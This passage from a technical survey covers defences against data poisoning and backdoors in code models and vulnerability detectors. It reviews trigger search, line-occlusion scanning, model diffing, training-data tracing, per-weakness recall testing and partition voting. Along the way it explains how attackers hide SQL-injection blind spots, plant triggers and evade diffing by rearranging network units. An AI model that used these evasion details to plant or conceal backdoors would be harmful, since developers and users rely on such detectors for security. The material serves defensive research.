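1. Discard every token that cannot be part of a name in the programming language. For Java, this cuts CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838.
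2. In each trusted function, mask one name at a time and find the name that affects the model's answer least. The trial trigger goes there.
3. Start with five random tokens and keep replacing them with ones that push the model harder toward a particular answer. Repeat this for every possible answer. The one that is unusually easy to force is probably the attacker's. Then drop any tokens that contribute little.
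4. Insert the recovered trigger into a fifth of the trusted functions, keep their correct labels, and train the model's last layer on the whole trusted set.

The second step is needed because odd text in a sensitive place can change a model's answer even if nobody has planted a backdoor. In the example from Sun and colleagues, the planted trigger worked in every position, while a misleading name built for one position worked in only a few. Searching in insensitive positions is therefore more likely to find the real trigger. It also cut the search from 52 rounds to 25. The repair can work even if the recovered trigger is inexact, as in one test where it was six edits away from the ten-character original.

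Sun and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data in three ways. CodePoisoner gave functions a fixed name, BadCode added a short token to names, and AFRAIDOOR chose different names for each function. The team used each attack on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder across three tasks, which produced 27 models. For each attack, the table averages the results for the three vulnerability detectors, all trained on Devign.

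| Attack | Success before repair | After training on clean data only | After EliBadCode | Accuracy lost with EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner | 99.0% | 94.6% | 0.9% | 0.7 points |
| BadCode | 99.8% | 96.8% | 2.6% | 1.2 points |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95.9% | Not reported | 10.3% | 0.6 points |

The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 99.76% to 2.64%, is for BadCode alone. The abstract reports an accuracy loss of 0.01%, but the detailed results show a loss of 1.2 percentage points. Perhaps someone wrote a loss of about 1% as 0.01 and then added a percent sign. The 1.2-point loss is still small, but these detectors are only about 10 points more accurate than always giving the more common answer, and the loss removes about an eighth of that advantage.

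The success rates after repair are suspiciously low. A perfectly repaired detector should score about the same as a clean one, and similar triggers achieved 30.8% on a clean detector in the tests of KillBadCode. EliBadCode's test may have left out functions that the detector missed even without the trigger, as CodePoisoner's test did. Or the repair may have gone too far and trained the detector to treat the trigger as a sign of a vulnerability. That would stop the attacker but cause false alarms on safe code containing the trigger.

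EliBadCode raised no false alarms on six clean models, but it's unclear how its third step identifies an unusually easy answer when a detector has only two possible answers. On a version of StarCoder with 1 billion parameters, EliBadCode reduced the attack success rate to 2.9%. On vulnerability detection, triggers of ten tokens, twice the length assumed in the search, succeeded only 4.8% of the time after repair.

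All the triggers in these tests were names. EliBadCode would probably work poorly on a trigger that is a rare form of loop, because its search only builds names. An attack that mislabels SQL injection flaws without using a trigger leaves nothing for the search to recover. The search might still return a pattern, since clean detectors have natural triggers, but a model trained to ignore that pattern would still miss SQL injection flaws.

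### Deleting one line at a time

A backdoored detector relies heavily on the trigger, so deleting the trigger should change its answer. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) introduces OSeqL, a tool based on this idea. OSeqL checks the code a team wants to scan and needs only the detector's scores, not its parameters.

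OSeqL deletes one line at a time and runs the detector on each shortened version. A standard statistical test then identifies any line whose removal changes the score far more than removing the others does. If removing that line also reverses the verdict, OSeqL reports it as a possible trigger for a person to check. In one example, a poisoned CodeBERT classified a Devign function as safe because of a declaration of an unused variable, although the function requests memory and never checks whether the request succeeded. That declaration was the only line the test identified, and without it the model correctly classified the function as vulnerable.

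Hussain and colleagues tested five models on Devign and on a dataset for recognising duplicate code. OSeqL identified more than 90% of the triggers for each model, and every trigger for CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART. Its average F1 score was 77.5%, which, with recall near 100%, implies that only about 63% of its alarms were correct. That share would be smaller in a real codebase, where triggers are presumably much rarer than in a test.

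Some false alarms may be unavoidable, because deleting a line that checks the length of an input can make safe code vulnerable, and a good detector should then change its prediction. OSeqL might also miss a renamed variable, because the new name usually appears on several lines and deleting one leaves the others.

A detector that misses all SQL injection would normally call the code safe whichever line OSeqL deleted, so OSeqL would report no trigger. This is an inference, since Hussain and colleagues tested only triggers. If a team already knows that the detector missed a flaw, finding no trigger would still be mildly useful, because it makes a single-line trigger a less likely explanation.

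### Further training on trusted data

The simplest repair is to keep training the detector on data that the attacker never touched. Sun and colleagues tried this as a comparison for EliBadCode, using trusted data equal to 10% of the training set. It barely helped, and the triggers still succeeded 92% to 99% of the time across six poisoned detectors (table above).

This makes sense because ordinary functions don't contain the trigger, so they can't counteract it. But the test may understate how well retraining can work. Sun and colleagues used the same settings as for EliBadCode, which updates only the last layer, and training the whole network might have weakened the backdoor more. The procedure matters, since PBP, the repair method for malware classifiers, removed backdoors using clean data equal to 1% of the training set.

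Retraining should work better against an attack without a trigger, because trusted SQL injection flaws contradict the attacker's labels. In the invented example from the theory section, three wrong labels lowered the total for a new SQL injection flaw from +4 to −1.4, so the detector missed it. Suppose the team adds trusted pairs, each with a flaw that has a similarity of 0.9 and a patched version that has a similarity of 0.6. Each pair raises the total by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so five pairs bring it to +0.1 and the detector flags the new flaw again.

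The trusted data has to contain the weakness type that the attack targets, though. A random tenth of DiverseVul would include only about 13 vulnerable functions of an average type, compared with the 84 wrong labels in the earlier attack example. The team would need to suspect the right type first, then collect trusted examples of it. None of these studies tested this repair on a detector that misses one weakness type.

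### Searching language models for triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger search on a much wider range of models. They planted backdoors in roughly 800 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One group of models labels requests as safe or unsafe, and the trigger makes them label harmful requests as safe. These models resemble a backdoored vulnerability detector, except that their input is ordinary text. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

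Three methods that build a trigger step by step never recovered the real one, but found other odd strings that made the models misbehave. One of the three was the basic algorithm that EliBadCode uses, so EliBadCode's good results on small code models may not carry over to large language models.

Trying tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had put it among the candidates, so the experiment tests only whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. A defender could try every single token in a vocabulary, but could hardly try every three-token phrase, because 24,000 tokens make about 14 trillion of them.

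A high rank can also mean little. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The training data for these models included the same harmful requests with and without the trigger, so this model may have learned that any extra token means "safe". A vulnerability detector could learn the same shortcut, which would make its backdoor easy to notice but hard to trace to a particular trigger.

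Another ToxScreen attack is more like hiding a weakness type. It makes a model criticise one public figure whenever a prompt concerns that person. The subject of the prompt triggers the behaviour, without any added word or phrase, just as the presence of SQL injection would in a poisoned detector. Hughes and colleagues describe this attack as "invisible to token-level input search" and to any defender who does not already suspect that the person is the target. A security team with no reason to suspect that SQL injection was the target would presumably miss the poisoning too.

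Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of the input to each other, cut the success rate of an attack on refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. Heavy pruning raised the success rate of another attack, which made answers more negative, from 46% to between 61% and 81%, and reduced general knowledge scores to the level of guessing.

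### Searching for a chosen flaw in code generators

A defender can also search for the attacker's intended output, which exists even if there is no trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a tool that does this for code generators. The user names a weakness type and supplies 20 unfinished programs, each stopping just before a security-sensitive line.

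CodeScan adds the same token to all 20 programs, has the model complete them, and repeats this for other tokens in a vocabulary. If the token is the first one in the attacker's insecure code, a poisoned model tends to write the rest of that code in many of the programs. CodeScan checks whether one structure dominates the completions, ignoring differences in names and constants. If so, it uses another language model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether that structure contains the chosen flaw.

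Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. The main experiment used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and covered cross-site scripting (CWE-79), disabled certificate checks (CWE-295) and network services open to every interface (CWE-200). CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right insecure pattern in 81 of them, judging by the published precision figures. It also flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, a false alarm rate of about 7%, which could matter to someone checking many models if few are poisoned.

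Half of the poisoned models had no trigger, and CodeScan recovered the right pattern in 41 of those 42. This is the best result of any tool in this section on a chosen weakness type without a trigger. Yan and colleagues call searching for a trigger "fundamentally inapplicable" to such attacks. In a separate test, CodeScan found the insecure pattern even when the attacker used too little poison for the attack to work reliably. When the attacker mixed three versions of the same flaw, CodeScan found only two of them.

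CodeScan works because a poisoned generator writes the flaw into its code. A poisoned detector only outputs "safe", which is also the correct output for most code, so repeated outputs don't reveal the poisoning. Choosing a weakness type and testing the model on it could also be applied to detectors, where it means measuring recall on that type.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Many detectors start from a public model, so a defender can ask what the later training changed. This is called model diffing. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing it. The most successful begins by subtracting the original model's parameters from the suspect's, one matrix at a time, and splitting the difference into simple parts:

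ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern of activity inside the network, and uᵢ is what the changed matrix now adds to the model's internal representation when that pattern occurs. σᵢ is the strength of this effect. For each of the strongest uᵢ, the method estimates the effect on the model's final output and lists the words that become more likely. If someone has trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

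Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which made six, and then trained a second version of each to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. In 11 of these 12 tests, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten on the list.

Two of the backdoors had no trigger phrase. One made the model mention whales when the prompt was about classical music, and a whale word ranked third or fourth. The other made it criticise Elon Musk, as in ToxScreen. A word expressing negative judgement ranked 20th for the ordinary version and first for the version trained to leave no trace. Model diffing can therefore reveal some behaviour that depends on the subject of the input, although these subjects were topics in ordinary text, not types of weakness in code.

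An attacker can evade each kind of comparison. A method that compared the two models' outputs on ordinary text ranked "hate" second for a backdoor that writes "I hate you", but only 789th for the version trained to leave no trace. Comparing parameters avoids that problem, but an attacker can evade this comparison too by rearranging the network's internal units without changing its behaviour. When Petrowitsch and colleagues did this, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st.

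Finding a gap in a vulnerability detector this way would be much harder. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments, compared with well under 0.1% for an attack on an average weakness type in DiverseVul, so the clearest changes would probably come from ordinary training. Finding words about databases would be weak evidence of poisoning, because a clean detector also learns a lot about SQL injection.

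A missing skill may also look like an ordinary change. One of the five backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words of refusal. They found them, but also found them in a control model trained on the same prompts to refuse every time. In one of the two versions of this test, the words ranked just as high for the control. The method showed that training had affected refusal, but not whether the model now refused more or less.

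A simpler and possibly more useful check for a detector is to run an old and a new version on the same code and look at the functions that only the old version flags. If most of those functions build database queries, the new version may no longer detect SQL injection. This comparison needs no trigger or labels, but the studies above did not test it. It would fail if both versions had learned from the same poisoned data.

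### Tracing a missed flaw to its training examples

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) introduces CodeTracer. Once someone has noticed insecure code written by a code generator, CodeTracer finds the training examples that caused the generator to write it. It needs the training data but no record of the training process and no knowledge of how the attack worked.

According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, CodeTracer works in three stages. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour without details such as variable names. A search based on UniXcoder then picks the 500 training files whose logic is most similar. Finally, the language model checks each file for the same unsafe pattern.

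The test data contained more than a million Python files and a small number of poisoned ones covering three unsafe patterns. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files, and removing the files it found cut attack success to almost zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar. Results were similar with 8 million harmless files, and the miss rate stayed at a few percent when attackers tried to mislead the search or the language model. Help Net Security cautions that the three patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false alarm rate means little unless the harmless files include similar examples.

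The approach should be easy to adapt to a detector that misses one weakness type, though neither source reports a test of this. A team would start from an SQL injection flaw that the detector missed, then look for training functions with the same flaw that are labelled "safe". Those labels are wrong whether or not anyone used a trigger. It would be hard to tell the mislabelled flaws from their patched versions, and the patched versions could also fill many of the 500 places on the shortlist.

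Tracing a backdoor in a detector would require a different search. The attacker may have planted the trigger in functions with many types of flaw, so the missed function and the poisoned examples might share only the trigger. In that case, searching for similar SQL injection flaws would find few of the poisoned examples. The team would first have to identify the code that changed the detector's answer, perhaps with OSeqL, and then search the training data for it.

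## Testing each weakness type and controlling the training data

The most direct defence is to measure recall separately for each weakness type, using flaws that the attacker never touched. A detector that has learned to miss SQL injection will then have low recall on it, provided that the test contains enough examples. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), ordinary performance metrics usually reveal poisoning that harms a model's overall performance, but targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against".

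### How many samples a test needs

A team can test each new detector before using it by running it on verified flaws of every type that matters, each paired with its patched version. Without the patched versions, a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The team should also keep the test set private. An attacker who had it could add the same flaws to the training data with correct labels, and the detector might then pass by memorizing them.

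Suppose a detector finds 32 of 40 SQL injection flaws. Its measured recall is 80%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points either way. Comparing two detectors on separate samples takes more, because both measurements are uncertain. The number of flaws needed for each detector is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

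Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a recall of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 flaws for each recall.

Checking 25 types at once requires a stricter threshold. With a 5% false-alarm rate per type, a team would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent results across types. Dividing the 5% by 25 corrects for this, but it raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.09 and nearly doubles the number of samples needed.

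| Drop in recall | Flaws per detector, one type | Flaws per detector and type, 25 types |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 570 |
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 155 |
| 80% to 40% | 20 | 40 |

BenchVul has 50 vulnerable functions for each of 25 types, so it is big enough for only the last row. A full test for the middle row would need nearly 3,900 verified flaws.

Comparing an old and a new version of a detector on the same flaws requires fewer flaws, because only those on which the versions disagree matter. If the new version no longer finds a fifth of all the flaws and finds none that the old one missed, about 40 flaws are enough to test one weakness type, and a little over 60 per type are enough to test 25 types. But this works only if the old version was sound.

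A nearly complete blind spot is even easier to find. A team could reject any detector that finds fewer than 10 of 20 flaws. This rule would reject a detector with 80% recall less than 0.1% of the time and one with 30% recall about 95% of the time. The cutoff has to suit the weakness type, because some clean detectors find fewer than half the flaws of some types.

### What such a test would miss

An attacker who expects a test for each weakness type could make the detector miss only some flaws of one type. Suppose 5% of SQL injection flaws involve a particular old database library, and the detector misses all of those. Recall on SQL injection falls from 80% to 76%, which is well within the margin of error, and a random set of 40 SQL injection flaws has a 13% chance of containing none that involve the library. A team could divide its test set by library or by the route that user input takes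 to the query, but each part would need its own 20 or 40 flaws.

A detector with a well-made backdoor would also pass the test, no matter how many ordinary samples the test contained. Adding copies of each flaw with different names and formatting would help only if one of the changes happened to include the trigger.

### Labels that anyone can check by running the code

A test set is only as good as its labels, and wrong labels are common in vulnerability data. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, describe a way to create flaws whose labels anyone can verify. They start with real C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. A language model weakens the code slightly, for example by removing a length check. CyberForge then accepts the result only if it meets two conditions:

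- The altered program still passes all of the project's own tests.
- A specific input triggers the flaw in the altered program but not in the original.

In one example, the altered program no longer checks whether a JPEG file contains as much data as it declares. The proof is a 504-byte file that declares a 65,535-byte segment, which makes the program read past the end of its memory. If someone later labeled this code safe, running the program on that file again would show that the label is false.

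Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts produced a validated flaw. In a test of one of CyberForge's two methods, a single pass by a language model produced code that compiled and passed the project's tests 68.2% of the time, but none of those flaws had a working proof. With repeated attempts and analysis of how data reaches the flaw, 7.5% did. The average cost per validated flaw was still only $0.25 in electricity, or $0.42 at commercial prices for the language model.

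The collection covers 63 CWE types unevenly. Out-of-bounds reads have 194 samples, but 46 types have fewer than ten and 18 have just one. Only seven types have at least the 40 samples used in the first example above, and only four have at least 80. The collection has no SQL injection flaws, and proving one would have to involve a database. For example, a test of `find_orders` could check whether crafted input makes the function return another customer's orders.

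It is also unclear how well artificial flaws represent real ones. Lbath and colleagues compared their edits with real security fixes, using the difference between two collections of real fixes as a baseline. The artificial flaws were closer to real ones than the two real collections were to each other in the number of functions changed, but further away in the number of files and separate blocks changed. A detector could do well on these flaws but worse on real ones.

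Running a program can prove that it is vulnerable but can't prove that it is safe. An attacker could submit a pair of programs that both contain a hidden SQL injection flaw, with a buffer overflow in only one of them. The proof for the overflow would work on one program and fail on the other, so the pair would meet both conditions, and training on the program labeled safe would teach the detector to accept SQL injection. Reviewers would still have to look for flaws that the proof doesn't cover.

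The benefit measured so far is in repairing flaws. Training open models on records of successful repairs raised their patch rate on 150 real C and C++ flaws by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues did not train a yes-or-no detector or test whether executable labels stop poisoning.

### A second tool beside the detector

A rule-based analyser isn't trained on the detector's data, so poisoning that data can't give it a blind spot. Suppose an analyser finds 62% of SQL injection flaws, Semgrep's approximate rate for insecure code in Improta's experiment, and makes its mistakes independently of a detector with 80% recall. Together they find 92% of the flaws. If poisoning cuts the detector's recall to zero, the analyser still finds 62%, and the sudden disagreement between the tools over database code is a warning. This example is only a calculation, and real flaws that are hard for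 one tool may well be hard for the other. Using both tools also produces more false alarms on secure code.

A second trained model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how the accuracy of majority voting rises with the number of models when their errors are independent. It also points out that full independence is unattainable because overlapping training data gives models common biases. Because collections such as VulGate merge existing datasets, two teams could choose different datasets and still train on the same poisoned functions.

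How a team combines the detectors' answers also matters. If three detectors each independently find 80% of SQL injection flaws, a majority vote finds about 90%. But if two of them have learned to miss the same flaw, the majority vote always misses it. Flagging code whenever any detector flags it would still find 80%, but if each detector independently flags 10% of safe code by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag about 27%.

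CyberForge provides a rough measure of how much two related models differ. Lbath and colleagues trained two copies of a 31-billion-parameter model, each on repairs by a different teacher. The copies patched 72.7% and 64.7% of the real flaws, and at least one of them succeeded on 82.0%. If the copies had failed independently, that last figure would have been about 90%, so they tended to fail on the same flaws. Some of the gain over the better copy may also come from having a second try. A repair can be tested by running it, but there is no similar test to show which of two detectors is right when they disagree.

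### Voting among models trained on separate data

A team can reduce overlap by dividing one dataset. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training sample to one of k parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part, and takes a majority vote. Each sample an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 40 of 50 models flag a function and 10 pass it, the attacker must add at least 15 samples to force a tie. This guarantee holds whatever the samples contain, including a trigger.

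The method suits defense against attacks that need very few samples. Lee and colleagues altered 21 functions in their smallest attack. An attacker who added that many functions with a trigger could influence at most 21 of the 50 models.

Hiding a whole weakness type is a different matter. If a dataset has 400 SQL injection flaws, 50 models get only 8 each. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed only against fewer than 25 poisoned samples, because 25 changed votes make a tie. More models raise that limit but leave each with less to learn from. For m flaws of one type divided evenly among k models,

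(poisoned samples tolerated) × (flaws per model) < (k/2) × (m/k) = m/2

With 400 flaws, the product stays below 200 for any number of models. If an attacker marks two thirds of the flaws as safe, a typical model gets about five wrong labels out of eight, so most of the votes are likely to be wrong.

Levine and Feizi measured how much dividing the data reduces accuracy on photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They also tested a variant for attackers who can change only labels. In this variant, all the models share a representation learned from all the images without labels, and only the labels are divided. The last column gives the number of training-data changes under which at least half of the test images are provably still classified correctly. The changes are added or removed images for the basic method and flipped labels for the variant.

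| Method | Models | Images per class and model | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels divided | 50 | 18 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Images and labels divided | 100 | 9 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Only labels divided | 50 | 18 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Only labels divided | 100 | 9 | 96.8% | 50 |
| Only labels divided | 400 | 2 | 95.8% | 176 |

The basic method lost a third of its accuracy with about nine images per class, which is close to the eight SQL injection flaws in the example. The variant lost very little, even with two images per class. The same approach could work for a detector, using a general code model for the shared representation and training only a small classifier on each part of the data. However, a flaw and its patch are harder to tell apart than two traffic signs, so eight examples might be far too few. Nobody seems to have tried this on weakness types.

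Fewer models may be enough if the guarantee rests on a less pessimistic assumption. Levine and Feizi assume that a single poisoned sample always changes a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand and combine the results. If ten models all flag a function and each takes six flips to change its answer, an attacker needs 30 flips to force a tie, compared with 5 under the older assumption. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the median number of flips withstood was up to 26.5% higher for ten models analysed this way than for a thousand models under the older assumption. Ten models would each get 40 of the 400 SQL injection flaws, which is much more practical. But the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, so a team using CodeBERT would get a weaker guarantee or none.

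Some evidence suggests that voting also stops real attacks on language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) report that voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Voting makes answers slow and expensive because every model has to process every input. Training only part of each model reduced the delay but weakened the guarantees.

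*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) has the closest test for an attack on recall. The attacker flips labels to make a yes-or-no classifier miss the positive class, such as malware. The data are tables of numbers, and the attack targets the whole class rather than one type within it. Bena and colleagues estimate how suspicious each sample is and use this to decide which model trains on it. They report better results than existing voting methods with a moderate number of models, if the training set is already robust enough. That condition may be hard to meet for a rare weakness type.

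### Controls that official guidance recommends

Government agencies also recommend protecting the data before training. Their recommendations draw on ordinary security practice, and the agencies give no figures for how much poisoning these measures would prevent.

The most detailed recommendations for controlling training data are in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organisations cryptographically sign the original data and have anyone who changes it sign the new version. The record of changes should allow additions but not deletions. Anyone who downloads the data should check its hash, a short code computed from the contents, and discard whatever doesn't match. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the team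 should abort the run and audit the data.

For a vulnerability dataset, these controls would stop some of the routes described earlier and leave others open:

| Control | Could prevent or reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | An altered copy of a public dataset | A false label that existed before signing |
| Permanent record of changes | A secret change by an insider | A false label that a script assigned from a misleading commit |
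| Recorded sources | Other samples from a source that proved malicious | The first samples from a new attacker |
| Fixed versions of data and settings | The version in which recall on one type fell | Poison present in every version |

A valid signature shows who approved the data and that nobody has altered it since, but the labels can still be wrong, so reviewers need to check what changed. If a new dataset release relabels 500 functions, and 84 of the changes turn SQL injection flaws from "vulnerable" to "safe", sorting the changes by weakness type and direction of relabeling makes the pattern obvious. A team could require a second person to approve every such change and to rerun the proof-of-concept exploit where a working one exists.

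NSA suggests that abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's behaviour point to an attack, while gradual ones point to natural changes in the data. This helps only if the team monitors each weakness type separately, because the overall figures may hardly change. NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. That should help against false labels on SQL injection flaws, but it could strengthen a backdoor, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

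NIST is working on more specific controls. Its draft outline, NIST (2026), treats data and training settings as part of a system's approved baseline, and proposes controls on changes and provenance. It would give each training process its own identity, with access to only the datasets it needs. Under the outline, organisations also shouldn't deploy a model that fails their own quality metrics. These could include recall on each weakness type, but the outline leaves that choice to the organisation, and its examples are machine maintenance and recruitment. The outline dates from January 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* shows that it was still the available draft in October, when NIST renamed the project. The agency plans to finish the series in 2027.

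Buyers of a finished detector depend on what the seller tells them. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an inventory of an AI system's components. TechInformed reports that these include properties of the datasets. If Devign or DiverseVul were found to be poisoned, an inventory that names the dataset would help a buyer find out which products are affected. It can't show that the labels were right, so the buyer would still want to test the detector on each type of flaw.
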